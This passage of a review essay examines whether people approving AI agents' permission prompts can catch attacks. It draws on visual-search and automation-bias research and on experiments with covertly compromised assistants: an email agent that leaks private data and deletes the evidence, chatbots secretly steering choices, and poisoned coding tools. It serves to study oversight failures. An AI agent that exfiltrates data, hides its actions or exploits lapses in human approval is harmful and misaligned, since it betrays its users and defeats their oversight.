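Permission prompts are like bags at an airport scanner in that each one needs a yes or a no, and nearly all of them are harmless. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers.

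Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common and 30% of the same cancers at the low rate of ordinary screening. People may miss even more when targets are extremely rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Nobody knows what share of permission prompts are harmful, but for most users it is probably well under 1%.

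Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), offered a more hopeful explanation. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other things, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| | Misses when 50% of images had a tool | Misses when 2% did |
|---|---|---|
| Could not correct answers | 10% | 31% |
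| Could correct answers | 4% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but answered too fast. If the same is true of prompts, the clerk might realise her mistake a second after clicking, when the file has already gone. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 of the rarest targets, so the study can't rule out that rarity still mattered in the group that could correct their answers. Wolfe's team also found that people still missed targets fairly often when they were penalised for answering fast.

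*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), the largest summary of this research, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they said a target was present, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because striking results were more likely to be published, so the true average could be lower.

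An invented example shows how people can miss more without seeing any less. Suppose a reviewer forms a suspicion score for every prompt. Harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 2.5, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects anything above a threshold. Out of 1,000 prompts, 10 are harmful:

| Threshold for rejecting | Harmful prompts approved | Harmless prompts rejected |
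|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 of 10 (11%) | 105 of 990 (11%) |
| 2 | 3 of 10 (31%) | 23 of 990 (2%) |

Raising the threshold spares the clerk 82 pointless rejections but lets through two more attacks. That is worthwhile only if an attack does less harm than about 40 pointless rejections. This might be true for spelling corrections, but a higher threshold makes no sense for the clerk, because a pointless rejection takes her a few minutes and an attack wipes out her firm's customers' savings.

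She may not have chosen this behaviour, though. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe wrote that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it and can't correct it by reminding themselves that the search is important. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that his team tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one increased detection. That change, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms.

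In other arrangements, feedback can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where searchers were told after every answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback was usually that there had been nothing to find. A user who approves 500 prompts and sees nothing go wrong similarly learns that there is usually nothing to find.

### Errors with an automated aid

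Baggage screeners in these experiments searched by themselves, but the clerk has an assistant that, in effect, gives her the answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of such help in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students completed eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

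The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls this an error of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it. Failing to notice what an agent does in auto mode is the same kind of error. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these bad recommendations 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. This is an error of commission, as is approving a harmful request.

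The case for blaming users is stronger for these errors than for those of the radar observers. Unaided students caught 97% of the six events, so noticing them was well within a student's ability, and the correct information was on the same screen. But similar students did much worse on the same task with an aid, so the aid explains the errors better than the students' characters do.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors either. The students underestimated it, guessing that it correctly reported about 81% of events when it reported 94%. Those who said the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

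*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and separated two problems that people often confuse. Complacency means monitoring a system too little when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means making errors of omission or commission in decisions because of reliance on an imperfect aid. A clerk who never looks at what her assistant is doing because the phone keeps ringing is complacent. She shows automation bias if she reads "Send the requested file?" and takes the request itself as a reason to send it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

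"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation," a 2010 review, found automation complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and the review concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent automation bias.

Skitka's next experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. She and her colleagues gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, different instructions about the aid:

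| What the researchers told them | Bad recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and how people come to rely on aids too much | 2.59 |

Ordering people to check made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction, which is useful but far short of prevention. Nothing reduced omission errors. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind, although that person was also doing multiplication problems and so was perhaps about as distracted as a busy colleague.

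Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, which encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures. If the clerk approved the transfer because the prompt appeared while she was talking to a supplier, for example, a course on trusting computers less would probably not help her much.

### The work left to people

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process partly because they regard human operators as unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include handling rare emergencies. But an operator who seldom runs the process by hand gradually loses the skill and knowledge needed in an emergency.

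Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. In *Ironies of automation* (2020), a discussion of Bainbridge's paper, Adrian Colyer applies the point to people who are supposed to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

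Bainbridge overstated the evidence when she called monitoring for rare faults humanly impossible. Mackworth's observers still detected many signals after two hours, and breaks restored much of the performance they had lost. Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate is stronger, and it applies well to permission prompts. An accounts clerk who must approve an agent's actions is left to handle part of prompt injection, a problem developers have not solved. A programmer whose agent writes all the commands may also get less practice at recognising a strange one.

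### When checking less makes sense

The same experiments can support a more favourable view of people who stop checking. In Skitka's first study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They missed more events when the aid failed, but it worked often enough that they did better overall. Anyone who calls them complacent has to say how much checking they should have done, and constant checking would have removed much of the aid's benefit.

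This defence works best when all mistakes do about the same amount of harm, as they did in the simulator. An attacker tries to cause an especially harmful one. Skimming a thousand harmless prompts saves a user time, but missing the one that sends out the customer list could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

The students also had little incentive to do well, since they took part for course credit and their mistakes harmed nobody. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards made people less likely to miss rare targets, although rarity had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. People with more at stake may therefore do better than laboratory volunteers, but the mammographers had a lot at stake and still missed 30%.

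Some evidence suggests that holding people accountable helps. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tried to make professional pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect. When the researchers reanalyzed their data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

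Perhaps the pilots already felt so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter could do little to increase that feeling. Or conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The result gives an employer some reason to make clear that approvals matter, but it doesn't show that threatening to punish the clerk would have made her more careful.

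### Telling negligence from a normal lapse

The useful comparison is between the clerk and a trained, motivated person with the same prompt, workload and time to decide. If most such people would have rejected the transfer, the clerk probably fell below a reasonable standard. If many would have approved it, her click was a normal lapse. Her colleagues' usual behaviour isn't a sufficient standard, because a whole office can be careless.

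It is hard to decide what counts as "the same conditions." In Skitka's study, a student who missed three of the six events the aid failed to flag did badly compared with students who had no aid, but only a little worse than the average student who had one. Whether the aid should count as an excuse depends on who chose it. The clerk has to use her assistant, so she should be compared with other people who have to use it. If a developer turned on auto-approval himself, it is fair to ask what he would have noticed without it.

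A single miss also says little about the person who made it. Suppose that one clerk in ten is careless and misses 80% of harmful prompts, and that the rest miss 30%, like the mammographers. The chance that a clerk who has just missed one is careless is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

If she misses three in a row, and the misses are independent, it rises to about 68%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that when good reviewers fail often, they account for most failures.

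Real attacks are rare, so an investigator will usually have only one missed attack to judge the clerk by. The choices she made when she had time to think are then better evidence of fault than the click. She may have dismissed a colleague's specific warning that morning, or kept reviewing for three hours although her firm had told her to take breaks. If the firm had scheduled those three hours, they are evidence against the firm instead.

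## Whether users notice that an assistant has been compromised

Since 2023, a few research teams have tested people with AI assistants instead of radar screens or X-rays. They gave participants an assistant that secretly worked against them, and most participants noticed nothing. The experiments differed greatly in what there was to notice, so what we can conclude about the participants differs too.

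### Nine jobs with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited their 303 participants online, and most were graduates who used AI often. Each person did three of nine jobs, each time with the help of an agent that worked against them. One agent ranked a job applicant too highly, another reported a patient's depression score as dangerously high, and a third added $10 to a taxi firm's fare to make a rival look cheaper. In the job closest to the clerk's, an email agent sent private details to an outsider and deleted the evidence.

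After each job, people said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and both "Yes" and "Unsure" counted as sensing a risk. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

| Warning | Jobs in which people sensed something wrong |
|---|---|
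| One-time notice | 8.6% (47 of 549) |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% (36 of 180) |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% (45 of 180) |

Li and colleagues give only percentages, so the counts here are inferred from them. The percentages must be shares of jobs, not of participants as the paper says, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack at some point.

People with the reminder sensed something wrong more than twice as often as people with the notice. People with the alert sensed something wrong in nine more jobs out of 180 than people with the reminder, a difference that could easily be chance. The alert also requires software that has already flagged the agent's output as suspicious, and even with the alert, people sensed nothing wrong in three out of four jobs.

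The 8.6% figure may overstate detection, because every job contained an attack and nobody knows how often the same people would have called an honest agent's work questionable. On a stricter measure, which required them to describe what had gone wrong, they succeeded 2.7% of the time under the one-time notice. But the clerk could stop the theft just by noticing that the address was wrong, without knowing how the assistant came to use it, so the rate of useful detection was probably somewhere between the two figures.

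A much larger experiment also found that few users noticed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. Some used a chatbot secretly instructed to promote a random fifth of the catalogue. Only 22.3% of them reported any bias, though those who did could usually name the promoted books. The researchers scored each reader on the share of named books that were promoted, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9%. It fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, and rose only to 35.1% when readers were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels.

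In that experiment, the chatbot's operator did the steering, and readers who missed it lost very little. The results may not apply to an outsider stealing bank details, since people might look harder if they had more to lose. But the experiment included 2,012 participants and five AI models, so the low detection rates are unlikely to be specific to one sample or product.

### Inconsistent figures

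The paper by Li and colleagues is inconsistent in several places. The main text gives three nearly equal groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The tables are probably right. If 60 people saw the alert, 20 of them did each job, so every rate for a single job must be a multiple of 5%. The text gives four such rates, 15%, 15%, 40% and 50%, all of which fit.

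Random assignment would hardly ever produce groups of 183, 60 and 60 unless the researchers had planned unequal groups. If they added the two smaller groups later, for example, the people in them may have differed from the first group in more than the warning they saw.

Some of the rates conflict too. A passage on defences gives the share of people who perceived a risk as 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert, but the table gives 8.6% and 25.0%. The lower pair are probably the rates for correctly describing the attack. The text and the table also give different p-values, which express how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For example, people who noticed an attack had rated themselves beforehand as slightly more careful checkers. The p-value for that difference is 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, on opposite sides of the usual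 cut-off of 0.05.

In every version of the figures, most people notice nothing, so the main result is unaffected. However, the discrepancies make the smaller differences between groups hard to rely on.

### Confidence, suspicion and reassuring alerts

Before they started, about three quarters of the participants in Li and colleagues' study were confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's work. They were no more likely to sense something wrong than less confident participants, doing so in 8.0% of jobs compared with 8.9%.

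The evidence on whether scepticism helps people notice attacks is more mixed. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI on average than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), and more of them had seen AI fail before (81% against 65%). But when the researchers split people into two groups by initial trust, both groups noticed almost exactly the same share of attacks.

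Trust in the agent during the job made a much bigger difference. People with little trust sensed something wrong 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for everyone else. However, they rated their trust after finishing, in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything had seemed odd, and someone who has just caught an agent misbehaving will give it a low rating. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a "security mindset". They may be right, but their data can't show whether the suspicion came before or after the discovery.

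Many people who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack trusted AI more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This reaction is understandable, because a product that issues warnings looks monitored. It would be bad for the clerk, though, who would have let one attack through and become more trusting before the next.

The alert helped far more in some jobs than in others:

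| Job | Sensed something wrong with the notice | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues suggest that an interruption helps when people can check the output quickly. Someone who looks for a strange word in a letter can find it easily, but they would have to look up the right fare to notice a wrong one. Each cell in the last column has about 20 people, so 15% is only three people. Still, the email job most resembles the clerk's, and interrupting people there achieved little.

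### Poisoned coding tools

An earlier study of poisoned coding tools, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 214 computer science students and 24 developers. Only 12.2% said they often trusted code that an AI tool had written from a description, and nobody always did. Their doubts were about bugs, and only three people gave security as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 91.9% had never heard of poisoning.

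The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Each had to write three short programs, one to encrypt social security numbers, one to fetch records from a database and one to look up an internet address. Ten people had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, as ChatGPT does. Another ten had a poisoned tool that only completed what they were typing, and the rest had no AI tool. The table shows how many people's finished code had each weakness and, in brackets, how many of them had taken it from the tool's suggestion.

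| Weakness | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak form of encryption | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database open to attack | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Computer open to outside commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

People using the code-writing tool accepted 33 of 40 planted weaknesses, while people using the completion tool accepted 13 of 40. Most people with the completion tool began by searching the web for an example, so they already knew what they wanted to type and often ignored the tool. Those with the code-writing tool tended to skim the suggested code, check that it worked and hand it in.

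Nine of the ten developers without a tool left the database open to attack, so the poisoned tools don't fully explain that weakness. Oh and colleagues also had no group using an unpoisoned AI tool. Ordinary coding assistants suggest insecure code too, so part of the difference may come from relying on AI at all rather than from the poisoning.

These developers had a better chance of catching the problem than many of the people in the nine-job experiment, because the weakness was in a few lines of code on the screen. But the code did what the task asked, so running it didn't reveal the weakness. Time was also short, and one security specialist said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

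### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

People miss faults in an agent's work even when no attacker is involved. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six small Python tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told all the participants that the checks covered only the basics.

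Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three programs had performed. One participant said afterwards that a failure had made him suspect "a trap in the questions", so the improvement may reflect suspicion of the experiment as much as better habits. The faults also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

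The programmers' confidence was as poor a guide as in the nine-job experiment. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though finding and repairing a fault itself takes time.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent fault came straight after a task with failed checks, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). Only six people were in that second group, and across the whole experiment participants were no better at catching silent faults after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

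If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone relying on users to catch attacks, because a successful attack gives no sign of failure and usually comes after a long run of correct work. An attacker can also choose a fault that is hard to see, so users may notice deliberate faults less often than these accidental-looking ones.

### Does expertise help?

Skill seemed to help in this experiment. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Li and colleagues reported nearly the opposite effect of skill, an "Expert's Paradox" in which IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other people did.

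The evidence for the paradox is weaker than its name suggests. Professionals noticed less often than other users under all three warnings, but the gaps were small, and the paper reports no significance test for them. Across the three groups, professionals sensed something wrong in about 12% of jobs and other users in about 15%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five. The most striking example is a programming job in which none of the professionals noticed the attack and 8.1% of the others did. Those percentages are consistent with 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37, so the professionals would have had the higher rate if two of them had noticed.

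The poisoned coding tools produced no consistent pattern either. Eight of the 20 developers who used them were security specialists:

| Developers | Planted weaknesses accepted from the tool that writes code | From the tool that completes code |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Other developers | 22 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Specialists did somewhat better with one tool and much worse with the other. Only four specialists used each tool, so one unusual person could account for much of either difference. Oh and colleagues add that the other participants often copied safe examples from the web without knowing why they were safe, so their success with the completion tool had little to do with judgement. Years of programming experience had no reliable effect.

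Part of the disagreement comes from what each team meant by skill and what it asked people to find:

| Study | Skilled people | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 119 IT professionals | Say that something seemed odd |
| Oh and colleagues | 8 security specialists with a poisoned tool | Hand in code without the planted weakness |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 7 advanced Python programmers | Find and fix a fault |

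The advanced programmers had exactly the skill their task required. They also had written requirements, so they could work out what a correct program should do and test whether this one did it. The security specialists had no such requirements for security, and some of them didn't know the relevant rules of encryption. Knowing about computers gave the IT professionals no special ability to see that a flight booking contained somebody's medical history.

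Expertise therefore probably helps when it matches the particular fault and the expert has the time and a reason to use it. The evidence for this is thin, because the programmers rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It is much too thin to conclude that expertise makes people worse at catching faults. Expertise also gives employers limited protection, since the advanced programmers still left more than 40% of the silent faults in place.

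### Avoiding harm without noticing it

People can stop an attack without noticing it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, and could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

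Supervising the agent made people less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing nothing 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Yet people avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors, with 80% avoiding the ticked box, compared with 33% when they did the tasks themselves.

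Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. People often ended a task, without needing to identify the trick, when the agent did something they hadn't expected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Operator's behaviour may also have helped, because it often stopped to ask before a sensitive step. The researchers had chosen it as the most careful of the six agents they tested.

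The paper overstates how widespread the benefit was. According to the text, supervision reduced the risk in 14 of 16 tasks, but in the table people did better in ten, equally well in four and worse in two. About ten or twelve people did each version of each task, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough. Participants could also skip a recorded task without consequence, whereas a clerk who stops her assistant still has to do the work.

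Li and colleagues asked people what they had noticed but didn't measure how many would have refused a harmful action, which leaves a gap in the research on compromised agents. The clerk might reject a request to send a file to a strange address simply because she doesn't remember asking for it. If so, counting only the people who sense an attack would make users look more helpless than they are. It could also overstate how well users protect themselves, because a person may feel uneasy, answer "Unsure" on a questionnaire and still click Approve.

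### Whether a miss is a sign of carelessness

In the nine-job experiment, people given the one-time notice missed roughly nine in ten attacks. If people who were trained and motivated would miss about as many, then missing such an attack is almost no evidence that someone was careless.

The participants may not have been motivated to check, though, because they were doing invented jobs for about €9 an hour and a mistake wouldn't harm any real patient or customer. One of the Python programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he would check more if it mattered. Users also aren't careless for missing a compromise they have no way to see, and an email agent that deletes the evidence leaves few signs for them to notice.

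The Python experiment gives a better idea of how much effort people made, because the researchers traced what each person did about each silent fault. There were 71 cases:

| How far the checking got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for some other fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
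| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond what the experiment required. At least 14 came from people who had thought about what might go wrong and tested for it, so calling them careless would be unfair.

The 23 general checks are harder to judge. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could never reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. Some people asked the agent to check its own work, which is a weak test of an honest agent and a worse one of a compromised agent. A professional programmer who delivered code to a client after such a check might well deserve criticism, but a clerk who has never learned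 how to test an assistant's work would deserve much less.

In all of these experiments, people had to find the tampering for themselves. No participant saw a permission prompt that plainly named the customer list and an unknown address, so the results can't be used to excuse a clerk who did. Other researchers have tested approval screens directly.

### What a longer study could settle

An experiment that lasts an hour can't reproduce months of reliable service followed by one attack. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, although they were studying persuasion. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. Over the first four weeks, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Some of the chatbots then began quietly arguing against their users' views on universal basic income whenever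 the subject fitted the conversation.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the steered group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study.

A field study of compromised agents would face the same problem and need many participants. To test whether a new kind of prompt raises detection from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people per group who encountered an attack. If only 60% of participants encountered one, they would have to recruit about 333 people per group.

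Researchers could test this without a real attack. Employees could agree in advance to unannounced tests over several months, in which the agent would occasionally ask to send a dummy file to an address that the firm controls. The researchers would record whether people noticed, whether they approved the request, and how often they rejected harmless requests. The nine-job experiment lacks the rejection rate for harmless requests, which is needed to tell perceptive reviewers from those who find everything suspicious.

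Such a study could show whether detection falls over the weeks, and whether people stay alert for a day after a visible failure or only for one task. It could also compare experts with other people on work they know well. Most usefully for the clerk's case, some test prompts could plainly name the file and the address. The share of her colleagues who approved those requests on an ordinary busy morning would show how unusual a click like hers is.

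## What developers say about trust and what they actually check

Until somebody runs a study like that, the best evidence about ordinary working days comes from surveys of software developers and from vendors' usage records. Developers who approve an agent's actions without reading them may trust it too much, or they may distrust it but be short of time. Explaining the risks might help those who trust it too much, but it would do little for those who already have doubts. The reason also affects blame, because an employer who sets impossible deadlines is partly responsible for careless approvals.

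### Two surveys, two different questions

In its 2025 annual survey, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. Of the 33,244 who answered, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it (Stack Overflow, 2025). A year earlier, 43% had trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and 31% had distrusted it, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

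About 78% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally, so nearly half of all respondents must have been using tools whose accuracy they didn't say they trusted. But only 31% used AI agents at work, so the answers mostly concern suggested code rather than actions that needed approval.

In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question. It asked about trust in "the output from AI tools or AI agents", without mentioning accuracy, and offered answers with conditions attached. It received 14,304 replies:

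| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) added up the four answers that express some trust, got 87%, and called this "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options changed, and someone who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the most popular answer in 2026 without having changed her mind. The 31% also doesn't match the 33% that Stack Overflow published at the time. The share of people who viewed AI tools favourably rose only from 60% to 62%, on a question whose answer options changed less.

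The respondents also changed between the two years. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 68% of the 49,009 participants in 2025 answered the trust question. In 2026, 46% of 30,903 participants did. Neither sample was random, and Our World in Data points out that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells its archive of answers to companies as a way "to boost AI performance and trust".

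The 48% who trust output they can easily verify have a sensible attitude, but their answer doesn't show whether they verify anything. It also has little bearing on permission prompts, because a command has usually taken effect before anyone can check its result.

People who use AI more often are more likely to trust it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that about half of daily users (49%) trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Good experiences may have led daily users to trust the tools, or people who distrusted the tools may have used them less.

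### Reviewing the code but not the actions

An agent can read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code it writes, so a developer who reviews every line may still miss it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 203 users of coding agents separately about the code the agents write and the actions they take. They listed seven types of action, such as reading secrets, going online and running destructive commands, and asked how often users approved each one without close review.

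| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

Developers who reviewed code carefully were therefore hardly more careful about actions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes developers who often skipped close review for only one type of action. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for going online or using connected tools. Skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, but it is harder to defend when the action involves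 secrets or when a system's failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. The 65 developers who worked on such systems reported skipping close review more often than the others for six of the seven types.

Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their files did carry that habit over to its actions, and were less likely to approve four of the riskier types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check.

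Surprisingly, people who knew of incidents checked less. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. These developers may instead have been watching the agent work, since 57% of all respondents said they monitored its output and stepped in when necessary. Checking less may also have come first, because a developer who approves everything may see something go wrong and then count as knowing of an incident. The survey took place only once, so it can't show which came first.

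None of these explanations implies that knowing about incidents makes people careless. About two thirds of respondents were very or extremely worried about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands, which counts against blind trust as the main explanation. More worried developers were more likely to remove sensitive details before giving an agent a task, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting its access.

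Some answers also suggest that developers feel pressure. Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect). One respondent complained that the agent made more work than it saved, but said "we are very pressured to use it". These answers are about code, but the same pressure could plausibly affect how people answer permission prompts.

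Wu and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who volunteer for a 20 to 30 minute survey about coding agents are probably more interested in them than most developers are, so the 61% isn't an estimate for the whole profession. Self-selection could also distort the comparisons. If developers who approve everything and never read security news rarely answer such surveys, the 46 respondents who knew of no incidents would look more careful than such developers generally are. The researchers also discarded 251 responses completed suspiciously fast, some of which may have been genuine answers from people who also click through prompts.

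### How developers decide what to read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered detailed questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so many apparently think they can do that without reading the requests carefully.

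Most respondents had ways of saving effort. About a third looked at the file named in the request, and a quarter looked at the command or title. Checking the file name is sensible, but it would not have caught the misleading GhostApproval prompts. Respondents also focused on what seemed dangerous: 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% looked harder at unexpected ones. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to approve requests that only involved reading. That makes sense for preventing damage to files but protects less against theft, since an agent that reads a password may then be able to send it to someone. Many respondents recognised this danger, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

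Trust explains some of the lapses. A third of respondents had become less careful about requests over time, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. This could be growing trust, or it could be habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message simply because they have seen it many times.

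Other interviewees described pressure. One said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." The same man said he trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." If he can hold both views, a single survey question about trust is unlikely to predict what he will approve.

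Salerno and colleagues conclude that vendors shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have been tired or in a hurry. This matters for products that learn from past decisions what to approve automatically. It also matters after an attack, because a developer who approved the same kind of command 200 times may not have considered it safe.

This study's participants were volunteers, many from the researchers' own contacts and online forums, and they described their habits from memory. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing how people reason than for estimating how common each kind of reasoning is.

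### Reports of damaged files

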